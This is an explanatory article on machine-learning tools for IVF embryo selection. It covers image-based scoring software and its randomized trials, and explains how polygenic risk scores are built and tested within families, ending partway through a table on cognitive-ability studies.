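# Machine learning in embryo selection and who gets to define defect

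## How IVF embryos are tested and ranked

Embryo selection means choosing which embryo to transfer to the uterus first when in vitro fertilization (IVF) has produced several. In IVF, a doctor takes eggs from the ovaries, embryologists fertilize them in a laboratory, and the doctor later places one of the resulting embryos in the uterus. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in 1978. In 2024, about 100,000 American babies came from IVF, or 2.8% of all births, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* For most of IVF's history, embryologists chose among embryos by looking at them through a microscope. Some clinics now use software that scores pictures of embryos. A few companies also sell rankings based on each embryo's DNA, with estimates of the future child's risk of diabetes or schizophrenia and, in some cases, of the child's height and IQ.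 Any such ranking requires someone to decide first which outcomes are better.

### One IVF cycle

A cycle begins with about ten days of hormone injections, which bring many eggs to maturity instead of one. A doctor draws the eggs out of the ovaries with a needle, in a minor operation under sedation. Embryologists mix the eggs with sperm, or inject a single sperm into each, and keep the fertilized eggs in an incubator. By the fifth or sixth day, the surviving embryos have become blastocysts, balls of a hundred or more cells. A cluster of cells inside will form the fetus, and an outer layer, the trophectoderm, will form the placenta.

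If the patient wants genetic tests, the embryologist then takes a biopsy of a few cells from the embryo's outer layer. Orchid, a Californian testing company, works from five or six cells. A sample this small holds very little DNA, so the laboratory has to copy it many times before a machine can read it. Meanwhile, the clinic freezes the embryos. Orchid returns its results in one to two weeks, and in a later month the doctor thaws the chosen embryo and transfers it, while the others stay frozen.

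Some eggs and embryos fail at every step. As a rough guide, a woman of 35 might produce twelve eggs, of which seven or eight fertilize normally and three or four become blastocysts. Two or three of those will be euploid, meaning they have the normal number of chromosomes. The share of blastocysts that are euploid falls from about two thirds at 35 to about four in ten at 40, and after 42 many cycles yield none. Some patients do far better. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a mid-2025 blog post by a customer of two of the testing companies, mentions couples with as many as ten embryos.

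Roughly a third to a half of euploid embryo transfers fail to produce a birth, and the patient then tries the next frozen embryo. A ranking therefore sets the order in which embryos are tried. A patient with two embryos may well use both, whatever their scores, which reduces the benefit of ranking them.

### What the tests detect

Preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) examines an embryo's DNA before transfer. The most common form, PGT-A, counts chromosomes. Embryos with an extra or missing chromosome usually fail to implant or miscarry, but some survive, such as those with the extra chromosome 21 that causes Down syndrome. The count is fairly reliable for the sampled cells but less so for the whole embryo, because those cells come from the part that becomes the placenta and an embryo can contain a mix of normal and abnormal cells.

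Doctors disagree about how much PGT-A helps. A review by Smolarczyk, Szeliga and colleagues (2025), in *Foretelling the Future*, cites research in which it raised birth rates among older women but not among younger ones. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body of US fertility doctors, nonetheless puts PGT-A first in a proposed order of genetic tests for IVF patients. It adds that the test raises the cost of treatment and does not change the embryo.

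PGT-M looks for a single-gene disorder that the clinic already knows runs in the family. It checks each embryo for a variant, a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, often by one chemical letter. Most variants have no noticeable effect, but a few can cause a disease by themselves. A parent with the variant for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that usually starts in middle age, passes it to half of their children on average. PGT-M shows with near certainty which embryos have the variant. Smolarczyk and colleagues describe a version for people who have an affected relative but would rather not learn their own status. The clinic tests the embryos, transfers an unaffected one and never tells the patient what it found.

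They also describe a use of PGT-M that has little to do with the future child's own health. Parents of a sick child sometimes want a second child who can donate matching stem cells from the umbilical cord. The laboratory then looks for an embryo that is free of the disease and also matches the sibling's tissue type, and only about 16% of tested embryos pass. So clinics were choosing embryos for reasons other than a defect in the rejected ones well before anybody sold a score for height. (A further test, PGT-SR, finds embryos with rearranged chromosomes when a parent carries such a rearrangement.)

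The risk of most common diseases, such as heart disease and type 2 diabetes, depends on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, along with diet, income and luck. To find these variants, researchers run genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people, often hundreds of thousands, to see whether each variant is more common in those with the disease than in those without it. The associations are statistical, and many of the variants identified are markers that sit near the real cause or reflect the family's circumstances.

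A polygenic score turns that list into one number per person. The program counts how many copies of each listed variant the person carries, multiplies each count by the strength of that variant's association, and adds the results. Polygenic embryo screening (PGT-P) does this for embryos and ranks them by score.

A polygenic risk score is much less definite than a PGT-M result. Astral Codex Ten reports figures from Genomic Prediction, the oldest company in the field, that put the chance of type 2 diabetes at 30% for the average person and 20% for a child from the lowest-risk embryo of five. By those figures, one in five selected children would still develop diabetes, and seven in ten would have avoided it without any test. Parents who transfer an embryo without the Huntington's variant can expect a child without Huntington's, whereas choosing the embryo with the best diabetes score only somewhat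 lowers the child's risk, and the parents will not learn for forty or fifty years whether the child develops the disease. No one has yet followed selected children for long enough to check the predictions, and Smolarczyk and colleagues found no published clinical research that comprehensively evaluates whether the strategy works.

### Where machine learning comes in

Machine learning models score embryos from photographs or from their genomes. Cameras in the incubator photograph the embryos as they grow. Developers train a neural network on pictures of past embryos whose outcomes the clinic knows, and the network then scores new embryos by how closely they resemble the ones that implanted. For genomes, even a simple polygenic score is a statistical model fitted to a huge set of human data, and some companies now use more elaborate models. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, released a family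 of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the intelligence model uses about 7 million variants.

The image score predicts whether transferring an embryo will lead to a pregnancy in the next few weeks, while the genome score predicts risks the resulting person may face decades later. The two scores can easily favor different embryos, and the patient then has to weigh a better chance of having a child at all against a lower predicted risk for the child.

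Neither kind of software alters an embryo, and no company in this market edits DNA. Press coverage of "designer babies" tends to blur the difference between selecting embryos and editing them. A ranking can only order the embryos a couple already has. If all of them carry a high risk of schizophrenia, the top-ranked embryo does too. Ranking also requires at least two embryos, which some couples don't have.

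### The companies

In 2019 Genomic Prediction, which sells its tests under the name LifeView, reported the first clinical case, in which a couple's embryos were scored for type 1 diabetes. Smolarczyk and colleagues relay the company's claim that it was working with 150 clinics on six continents a year later. The company calculates its scores from the same biopsy used for PGT-A, so the patient needs no extra procedure, and combines them into a single "embryo health score". It has kept to disease, but the conditions it has offered to screen for include idiopathic short stature (being very short for no known medical reason) and intellectual disability, which are medical names for the low ends of height and intelligence. One of its founders, the physicist Steve Hsu, has been franker about demand. Martschenko and Trejo, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*,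 quote his remark that people would be interested in a tool that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT.

Orchid followed in 2023. Genomic Prediction reads a selection of important variants, but Orchid sequences nearly the whole genome of each embryo, which lets it combine PGT-A, PGT-M and polygenic scores in one report. It can also detect mutations that neither parent carries, some of which cause autism or developmental disorders. Orchid, whose slogan is "Have healthy babies," does not predict height or IQ.

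Companies began openly selling predictions of embryos' traits in the summer of 2025. Nucleus, which had until then sold genetic tests for adults, announced that patients could forward their embryos' raw data from Genomic Prediction and receive predictions of height, IQ, eye color and handedness. Within weeks Herasight emerged from secrecy, offering scores for 17 diseases and its own IQ predictor. It also criticized its rivals' methods, especially Nucleus's, in unusually harsh terms. Astral Codex Ten covered the dispute in detail, though its author says the post began as a request from Herasight and probably reflects that company's view best.

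The table lists what each company offers. Genomic Prediction's price is the one Astral Codex Ten listed in mid-2025, and Orchid's comes from the company itself. Nucleus's price comes from *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026), and Herasight's comes from Al Majalla. These prices exclude IVF itself, which costs $15,000 to $20,000 a cycle in the United States.

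| Company | Disease predictions | Trait predictions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | About a dozen common diseases, plus a combined health score | None | $3,250 for five embryos |
| Orchid | Chromosomes, single-gene disorders and common diseases | None | $2,500 per embryo |
| Nucleus | About 2,000 hereditary diseases, plus common ones | Height, BMI, IQ, eye and hair color, baldness, acne, left-handedness | About $6,000 for up to 20 embryos |
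| Herasight | Single-gene disorders and 17 common diseases | Height, BMI, IQ, longevity | Up to $50,000 |

Nucleus charged $5,999 at the launch in mid-2025, on top of the $3,250 for Genomic Prediction's test. Its price was $8,999 in December 2025 and about $6,000 in November 2026. Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* (2025) reported in December 2025 on the company's posters in the New York subway. One read "Have your best baby," and another put IQ at 50% genetic. Kian Sadeghi, the founder, told Al Majalla that the subway was the right place for a mass-market product.

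Polygenic screening of embryos is still uncommon. In May 2026, NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* reported the companies' own estimates that together they had screened thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, with dozens or possibly hundreds of babies born. Those births are a small fraction of the 100,000 American IVF births in a year. Interest is much higher than use. According to Al Majalla, nearly three quarters of Americans say they would use polygenic screening if they were already going through IVF.

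The latest dispute is about what Nucleus's advertising promises. The company said in September 2026 that, under its new model, the expected gap between the highest and lowest predicted scores among ten embryos is 14.3 IQ points. Since no patient would aim for the lowest, a more useful comparison is with an average embryo from the same batch. Nucleus's own method gives the top embryo an edge of 7.2 points over that average, and Komando cites an outside analysis that puts it at about 5. Most patients also get far fewer than ten embryos, and the company's figure for the gap among five is 10.8 points. If predicted scores follow a bell curve, which fits both published gaps, three embryos would span about 8 points, and the best would be roughly 4 above the average. All of these figures are model predictions, and no one has measured the IQ of a child chosen this way.

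On September 11 the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. According to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026), NAD thought the company overstated how accurately it could predict disease risk, height, IQ and eye color. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. In early December CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* still reported the "best baby" slogan as the company's pitch. ASRM holds that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for patients.

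Sadeghi has explained the word "best" in different ways. Sadeghi told Coast FM that it meant using science to reduce the risk of disease, but told NPR that the service was "genetic optimization" and that parents want "a better version of themselves". Customers also have to decide what "best" means. Arthur Zey, a technology worker, and Chase Popp, a teacher, had six embryos and a Herasight report that estimated risks for more than a dozen common diseases and predicted ranges for height and IQ. They cared most about a long life for their son. Zey told Al Majalla that they looked at the results and thought, "it kind of seems like this one is better."

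Most patients would like more help than that, and a combined health score provides it by weighting each disease according to its severity. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, Metacelsus (2026), a prospective father with embryos to choose from, asks where those weights come from. Heart disease counts heavily in the scores because it kills so many people today, but a boy born in 2027 would probably not develop it until middle age, when treatment may be very different. Different weights could put a different embryo first, even with the same DNA. Three questions therefore apply to any ranking, whether a company sells it as health or as optimization: what it predicts and how well, how much each outcome counts against the others, and who chose those weights (the parents, the company, or whoever produced the figures the company borrowed).

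## Ranking embryos from images

Embryologists who rank embryos by eye often use a scheme that David Gardner and William Schoolcraft published in 1999. They give a blastocyst a number from 1 to 6 for how far it has expanded, a letter for its inner cluster of cells, and another letter for its outer layer. An embryo graded 4AA has expanded well, and both groups of cells look good. The grade depends partly on who gives it, and ASRM puts agreement between embryologists at only about 60–70%. Two embryos can also receive the same grade, which leaves the choice to chance. Image-scoring software replaces or supplements the grade with a number that a neural network calculates from the picture.

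### From picture to score

Some systems need only a single photograph taken through a laboratory microscope, while others use time-lapse images from a camera inside the incubator. iDAScore, the system tested in the largest trial, uses time-lapse images. Its maker, Vitrolife, also sells the incubators. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) describes iDAScore's input as 128 images per embryo, each 256 pixels square, taken from 12 to 140 hours after insemination. Without being given a list of features to look for, the network extracts patterns of shape and movement in one part and processes them as a sequence in another.

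Developers train a neural network on images of past embryos, each with a label such as whether a pregnancy followed. The network starts with arbitrary internal settings and calculates a score for every embryo. The training program then adjusts the settings to bring the scores closer to the labels. After many rounds, the network can score embryos that were not in the training set. The clinic then transfers a patient's embryos in order of score.

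Embryo Predict, made by the American company Alife Health, works from a still photograph. Six networks assess the picture, and a formula combines their result with the patient's age, the day of culture and whether the egg came from a donor. The final score runs from 0 to 1.

### The choice of label

A developer can train a network on embryologists' grades, on whether the embryo implanted, on whether a heartbeat appeared some weeks later, or on whether a child was born. Grades are the easiest to collect because every embryo has one. But a network trained on grades learns to imitate the graders, including any mistaken habits they share, so at best it gives the typical grader's opinion more consistently. *Morphometric Blastocyst Assessment*, a study of blastocyst size and pregnancy outcomes, names reliance on manual grading as a difficulty for automation and cites a comparison of ten embryologists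 whose grading differed significantly.

Training on outcomes avoids some of this. Silver, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Prediction of Embryo Implantation Probability Using IVF Time-lapse Imaging*, trained their system on implantation, and Vitrolife trained iDAScore on clinical pregnancy. Patients want a live birth, but that takes months longer to record and depends on much that happens after the embryo leaves the laboratory. Even a failed implantation is an ambiguous label, since a sound embryo can fail to implant because of the uterus.

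A bigger difficulty is that most embryos have no outcome. The data behind the first version of iDAScore covered 115,832 embryos, of which clinics had transferred 14,644 with a known result, or about one in eight. Embryologists had picked those largely because they looked promising, and no one can say how many of the others would have become babies. Developers can leave the others out, but then the network trains on few poor-looking embryos. They can instead count the discarded ones as failures, which supplies far more data but treats embryologists' judgments as outcomes. If embryologists used to discard a viable type of embryo, the network learns to predict that this type will fail.

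The missing outcomes also distort comparisons between software and people. Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* cites a 2023 review in which AI models predicted pregnancy with 81.5% accuracy and embryologists with 51%. Studies of past transfers include only embryos that somebody chose to transfer. Embryologists get no credit for the bad embryos they had already rejected, and they have to distinguish between embryos that all looked good to a colleague.

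Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen embryo that succeeded has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A model can achieve a high AUC by predicting which patients are likely to conceive, such as from their age, and still be useless for choosing among one patient's embryos, which all share the same mother. Erlich, Saravelos and colleagues found in *Decoupling implantation prediction and embryo ranking* that adding clinical information about the patient improved the prediction of implantation but worsened the ranking of embryos within a patient's batch.

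*Clinical evaluation and predictive model development of AI-based non-invasive embryo selection* reports one of the most impressive figures, an AUC of 0.89 from 300 past treatment cycles. Its predictors included maternal age and ovarian reserve, which is a reason to discount the figure as a measure of ranking by image. *Towards Automation in IVF* (Cimadomo and colleagues, 2023) applied iDAScore to 808 past transfers of euploid embryos and found an AUC of 0.66 for live birth, about as good as the embryologists'.

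### Randomized trials

Between 2020 and 2022, Illingworth and colleagues enrolled 1,066 women under 42 at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Each had at least two early blastocysts on day five. An embryologist chose the best embryo by its Gardner grade, following a written order of priority. A computer then randomly assigned the woman to one of two groups. In one group, the doctor transferred the embryologist's choice, and in the other, the embryo with the highest iDAScore. Neither the doctor nor the patient knew which method had determined the choice until after the transfer.

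The trial tested whether the software was noninferior to embryologists, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 5 percentage points of clinical pregnancy. The researchers defined clinical pregnancy as a heartbeat at seven to nine weeks. The rate was 46.5% with iDAScore and 48.2% with the embryologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better with iDAScore, so the researchers could not rule out a loss larger than 5 points, and the trial did not show noninferiority. The live birth rate was 39.8% with iDAScore and 43.5% with the embryologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

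In about two thirds of the software group, iDAScore and the embryologist chose the same embryo, so the choice of method could make no difference to those women. A deficit of 1.7 points across the whole group therefore corresponds to about 5 points among the women whose embryo changed, though this estimate is very uncertain.

Pregnancy rates in both groups were far above the 35.4% the researchers had expected. They suspect that careful, uniform grading helped, along with the extra attention patients get in a trial. If they are right about the grading, a shared written protocol could give clinics some of the consistency expected from software. The higher rates made noninferiority harder to demonstrate, and the researchers estimate that a new trial would need about 7,800 patients.

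Among women who received a fresh embryo, the software group did slightly better, at 48.1% against 44.5%, but among those whose embryos had all been frozen first, it did much worse, at 49.5% against 61.3%. Illingworth and colleagues could not explain the difference. It may be chance, or iDAScore may give higher scores to embryos that tolerate freezing badly.

LOTUS, Alife's trial of Embryo Predict, had a more favorable main result. According to the clearance summary from the FDA (2026), the US medical device regulator, seven American clinics enrolled 444 patients, and the main analysis covered the 283 with at least two usable embryos. The pregnancy rate was 72.9% when embryologists saw the software's score and 68.0% when they relied on grades alone. Embryologists who saw the score could overrule it and did so for 25 of 133 patients, whose pregnancy rate was about as high as that of the others.

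In *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, Chang (2026) contrasts the failure of one trial with the success of the other and concludes that each product needs its own assessment. The advice is sound, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. LOTUS used a 10-point margin, twice as wide as the iDAScore trial's. Its confidence interval ran from 5.7 points worse to 15.6 better, so under a 5-point margin LOTUS would have failed too. According to the clearance summary, the data do not support improved pregnancy outcomes compared with standard care.

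Alife also compared the software's first choice with those of five embryologists for 1,257 imaginary patients, created by grouping 438 embryos with known outcomes. The software's choices had led to pregnancy in 62.3% of cases, compared with 61.0% for the embryologists' choices. Where all five embryologists agreed and the software differed, its choices did better by 8.6 percentage points. However, the groups were not real sets of siblings, so some of the advantage may have come from distinguishing between patients rather than between one patient's embryos, and nobody has reproduced it in a clinic.

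Trials of older time-lapse software also found no clear benefit. One trial assigned nearly 1,600 participants in the UK and Hong Kong to three groups. CUHK's *Clinical outcomes among three embryo incubation and selection methods in the study* (2024) gives live birth rates of 33.7% when embryos were selected using a time-lapse system's scores, 36.6% with ordinary grading of embryos left undisturbed in the incubator, and 33.0% with conventional culture and grading. The differences were not significant. Illingworth and colleagues describe two further trials of earlier algorithms, neither of which found a difference in ongoing pregnancies.

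### Time saved and births gained

*Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that if a patient eventually transfers every viable embryo, no ranking can change the total number of children she has from that batch. A better order could still bring a pregnancy sooner, with fewer failed transfers or miscarriages beforehand. That would benefit a patient who pays for each transfer or who gives up after two failures. The point also holds only if the clinic keeps every viable embryo. *Pregnancy AI* notes that laboratories discard some embryos because of their scores, and a wrong score at that stage can prevent a birth.

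The clearest measured gain so far is in staff time. In a side study of 38 patients, Illingworth and colleagues timed embryologists from opening a patient's file to choosing an embryo. The average was 208 seconds with manual grading and 21 seconds with iDAScore. Saving about three minutes per patient may well be worthwhile for a busy laboratory, but it doesn't explain why the patient should pay extra. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarizes research by Esca van Blarikom and Manuela Perrotta on how British and Dutch clinics present the technology. One British group charges £995 a cycle for an in-house AI tool, supported by retrospective studies that its own staff conducted and that show only a marginal gain. Dutch clinics are not allowed to charge for unproven extras in insured care, and most are cautious about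 AI.

### Instability, clinics and sex

A trained network always gives the same images the same score, which Cimadomo and colleagues count as an advantage over embryologists. But the score can depend on chance during training. Two networks trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting settings, can be equally accurate overall but lead to different advice for particular patients. An average such as the AUC doesn't show this difference. In embryo selection, two equally accurate versions of a product could rank different sibling embryos first.

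Clinics also differ in their cameras, incubators and patients. In the iDAScore trial, the ratio of the pregnancy rate with software to the rate without it ranged from 0.23 to 2.08 across centers, but each center had few patients, and every center's result was compatible with no difference. In LOTUS, Embryo Predict did about as well at unfamiliar clinics, with an AUC of 0.73, as at the two that had supplied training data, where its AUC was 0.72. Age seems to matter more. Chang reports that the AUC of embryo selection software rises from 0.596 for patients under 35, not much above the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.768 for those 43 and over, perhaps because older patients' embryos differ more in quality.

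Male embryos develop slightly faster on average, so a network that favors fast growth could favor boys without anyone intending it. Ueno and colleagues, whose study Illingworth and colleagues cite, found in a large set of past births that the share of boys rose with iDAScore, though not significantly. The randomized trial did not confirm this pattern. Boys made up 53.5% of the babies in the software group and 58.6% in the embryologists' group, but with fewer than 450 births in all, the trial could easily have missed a skew of a few percentage points. Human grading may also be skewed, given the higher share of boys in the embryologists' group.

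### Black boxes and interpretable models

Neither the embryologist nor the patient can see why iDAScore ranks one embryo above another. Critics of such "black boxes" want interpretable models, whose steps a person can follow. An interpretable program might score the inner cells and the outer layer separately and show how it combines the scores, so the embryologist could check each one against the picture. The critics' main worry is that an opaque network may rely on something irrelevant, such as the lighting at a clinic with unusually fertile patients, and then fail when a laboratory changes its microscope. They also object on grounds of consent, because if a score favored male embryos, patients would be selecting for sex without knowing it.

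Defenders reply that patients need to know whether a tool helps them have a baby, and that the only way to find out is to compare outcomes, since even a fully intelligible model may be useless. ASRM therefore asks for tests in real practice, preferably randomized trials. Illingworth and colleagues add that iDAScore correlates strongly with the features embryologists already grade, and that the clinical value of heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a score, is still unproven.

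This reply would be more persuasive if a black box had won a trial. The iDAScore trial also shows that outcome data may not explain a poor result. The researchers found one with frozen embryos and could only guess at the cause, whereas an interpretable model would have given them something to check. Writing for the public in Medical Xpress (2024), they concede that randomized trials, which take years, may not suit a technology that changes this fast. The trial tested the first version of iDAScore, and Vitrolife already sells a second. If clinics usually use a version that no trial has tested, they need some other way to notice when it goes wrong, which strengthens the case for interpretable models.

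### What "good" means for an image score

Vitrolife's *Fully automated analysis* describes iDAScore as ranking embryos by their likelihood of achieving a fetal heartbeat. A "good" embryo is therefore one that will probably lead to a birth. The training labels cover only the first few weeks of pregnancy and contain nothing about the health, looks or abilities of the children who followed, so a low score does not predict a sicker or less able child. Patients who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree on this target, because they came to the clinic to have a child. DNA-based rankings instead compare the children themselves, on the assumption that each embryo would become one.

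Cimadomo and colleagues found that iDAScore also weakly predicts whether an embryo is euploid, meaning that it has the normal number of chromosomes, with an AUC of 0.60. Few embryos with abnormal chromosomes would survive, so avoiding them is mostly part of predicting a birth. But ranking by image may also make the birth of a child with Down syndrome slightly less likely, even though nobody designed the software to treat the condition as a defect.

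## How polygenic scores are built and how accurate they are

Written as a formula, the weighted count behind a polygenic score is:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant that an embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), w₁ is that variant's weight, and m is the number of variants, which ranges from a dozen to more than seven million. The sum is easy to compute, but it is hard to find weights that predict disease, especially ones that predict which of two siblings will get it.

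### Learning the weights

The weights come from genome-wide association studies, in which researchers test millions of variants one at a time, as Alemu, Terskaya and colleagues explain in *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository* (2025). For height, researchers fit a line relating people's height to the number of copies of a variant they carry, and the slope is the variant's estimated effect. For a disease, they estimate how much each extra copy raises the odds of having it.

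These raw estimates make poor weights. Most effects are so small that random error obscures them, even in a study of a million people. Neighboring variants also tend to pass from parent to child together, so a variant with no effect can show almost the same association as a nearby one that does have an effect, and a score that includes both counts the effect twice.

The crudest remedy is to keep only the few variants with overwhelming evidence. Herasight found an example in reports that Nucleus customers received up to June 2025. Nucleus's score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) used just 12 variants, yet the risks in the reports implied that it explained 4% or more of the variation in risk. Herasight rebuilt the score and found that it predicted ADHD no better than chance in UK Biobank, a research database with genetic and health data on nearly half a million Britons. Herasight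 competes with Nucleus, but the published study that the 12 variants came from had also warned that they captured only a tiny fraction of the risk.

Genomic Prediction used a machine-learning method called LASSO. Instead of testing variants separately, LASSO fits all the weights together and looks for the set that makes this total as small as possible:

squared prediction errors + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

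The part multiplied by λ is a penalty on large weights. A variant keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. When two neighboring variants carry the same information, the program tends to keep one of them. Developers choose the value of λ that gives the best predictions in people outside the training data. The finished score typically contains thousands of variants and omits many others that have real but tiny effects.

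Newer Bayesian methods keep nearly all the variants. The program starts with an assumption about their effects, for example that most variants do nothing, many do very little and a few do more, and then revises it using the association results. Weak evidence shrinks a variant's weight toward zero but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. The program also uses a table of correlations to divide an association's estimated effect among neighboring variants. The latest versions add functional annotations, which are facts about what each stretch of DNA does, such as whether it is active in a certain type of cell or has stayed the same through evolution. A variant in a stretch with a known function starts with a higher probability of a sizable weight. Herasight's disease scores assign weights to about 7.3 million variants this way.

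Better methods can improve a score without new data. When Alemu and colleagues replaced an older Bayesian method with a newer one, predictive power rose by as much as 47% for traits whose association data had not changed. Height had the largest absolute gain, about 10 percentage points, but its sample had also grown the most.

### AUC and r²

For a disease score, the AUC measures how well the score separates people who have the disease from people who don't. As with image scores, adding age to the model can inflate the AUC. Herasight criticized Orchid for reporting an AUC for Alzheimer's disease from a model that included age, since age predicts Alzheimer's well but cannot distinguish between embryos. Orchid later added an AUC of 0.724 from a model without age. For type 2 diabetes, Herasight calculated that Orchid's headline number would correspond to an r² of about 17%, while another figure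 in Orchid's footnote would correspond to about 5%.

Researchers prefer to measure a score's accuracy by its r² on the liability scale. In the underlying model, disease risk is a continuous quantity, called liability, that nobody can observe directly. Genes, diet, luck and all other factors raise or lower it, and a person develops the disease if it passes a threshold. The r² is the share of the variation in liability that the score explains. It cannot exceed the heritability, which is the share due to all genetic differences.

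Suppose 30% of people eventually develop a disease and a score has an r² of 0.20. Under the model, someone whose score is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people's, has a 47% risk, and someone equally far below average has a 14% risk. The AUC is about 0.71. With an r² of 0.01, the same two people would have risks of 33% and 27%, and the AUC would be 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

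The accuracy of current scores varies widely by disease. Two rival groups have published the strongest sets for use in embryos. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* (Moore, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an r² of 0.21 for type 2 diabetes, the highest of its 17 diseases, and values above 0.15 for prostate cancer, hypertension and Alzheimer's. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.229 for type 2 diabetes. Scores for depression, however, explain only a few percent of liability, and the best ADHD scores explain about 1%.

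Herasight attributes part of the spread to sample size, since its diabetes score draws on data from about 250,000 people with the disease. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because association studies of depression have also included hundreds of thousands of patients. Doctors diagnose depression from symptoms that many different causes can produce, so the diagnosis is much less precise than a blood sugar measurement. Alzheimer's is a special case because one common variant, APOE ε4, has an unusually large effect.

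### Why siblings are a harder test

Developers usually measure r² in unrelated people, but patients need to compare embryos that have the same parents. A score can be less accurate among siblings than among unrelated people.

Population structure is the most familiar source of bias. Groups with different ancestry often also differ in wealth, diet or region. If a variant happens to be more common where schools are better, it will appear to raise educational attainment. The standard correction adjusts for broad ancestry, but *Estimation of direct and indirect polygenic effects and gene–environment interactions*, a methods paper on studies of parents and children, cites recent evidence that geography and mating patterns still lead to overestimates of genetic effects.

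People tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which geneticists call assortative mating. If tall people have children with other tall people, variants that increase height accumulate in the same families. The estimated effect of each variant then includes part of the effects of the others.

The third reason is that parents' genes influence how they raise their children, and children inherit half of those genes. A variant that makes parents read more could therefore be associated with a child's test scores even if it has no direct effect on the child. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, a study of Norwegian families, calls this genetic nurture and distinguishes it from the direct effect of a person's own DNA.

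Siblings share their ancestry, their parents and mostly their home. Each child randomly receives one of each parent's two versions of a variant, so if the sibling with the higher score gets the disease more often, the DNA is very probably responsible. Researchers can compare siblings directly, or compare a child's score with what the parents' scores would predict. Few databases include the parents' DNA, but software can partly reconstruct it from the children's. Alemu and colleagues note that reconstructing it makes better use of the data and avoids a flaw in direct sibling comparisons, which also pick up any effect of one sibling's genes on the other sibling.

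Such tests yield the ratio of the within-family effect to the population effect. At a ratio of 0.5, a given gap in scores predicts half as large a difference between siblings as between strangers, and r² falls to about a quarter of its population value because it depends on the square of the effect. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, argues that the benefit of selecting for a continuous trait depends only on the score's within-family accuracy and the amount of genetic variation among siblings.

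### Disease scores within families

Most disease scores seem to predict about as well within families as in the general population. Moore and colleagues found no decrease within families for 16 of their 17 scores, and the exception was osteoporosis. Cordogan and colleagues tested nine scores in 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families, and eight performed about as well as in the general population. Orchid's *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families* concludes that direct genetic effects account for almost all of the risk reduction its scores predict. By Herasight's count, however, Orchid has published such tests for only 6 of the 12 diseases for which it offers scores.

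The people who ran these tests mostly work for companies that sell polygenic scores. Moore and colleagues wrote their white paper for Herasight. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, co-wrote the rival preprint, as did Nathan Treff, who was the lead author on Genomic Prediction's 2019 report on the first clinical use of polygenic embryo screening. Steve Hsu, a founder of Genomic Prediction, wrote an earlier paper, *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* (2020), with Louis Lello and Timothy Raben. They tried 26 predictors on tens of thousands of siblings and found that the predictors usually kept most of their power when used to compare siblings. Even so, when one sibling had a disease and the other didn't, the affected one had the higher score only 55–65% of the time.

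Herasight and Nucleus have commercial interests, which is a reason for caution, but they also have a strong incentive to expose each other's errors, and they reached much the same result. That result is also consistent with *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the wider literature, which concludes that scores lose accuracy within families mostly for cognitive and behavioral traits and much less for disease.

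A study with few affected siblings can miss a moderate drop in accuracy, so "no decrease" may only mean that the data were too sparse to show one. In a later study, Herasight's researchers found just 461 people with Alzheimer's in their UK Biobank sibling sample, and most people in the sample were still younger than the usual age of onset. The evidence is better for common conditions that start earlier, such as hypertension. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined breast cancer scores in families and in embryos, does not recommend routine use, partly because scores perform less well among relatives and have not been fully tested in embryos.

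### The dispute over cognitive ability

Researchers disagree much more about intelligence. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (2025), Lin, Procopio and colleagues, academics mostly at King's College London, studied twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. They measured the population effect in unrelated people and the within-family effect in fraternal twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings but the same age. The within-family effect was about half the population effect for general cognitive ability and 87% of it for adult height.

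Herasight's researchers got a very different result with the company's own score. In 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank, the within-family effect on a short reasoning test was 88% of the population effect. Among 736 pairs of American children, it was 96%. Everyone who wrote the study is a Herasight employee with shares in the company. The table gives the effects as standardized coefficients, which run from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one.

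| Trait | Study | Population effect | Within-family effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, adults | Lin and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.53 | 87% |
| Body mass index, adults | Lin and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Cognitive ability, childhood | Lin and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
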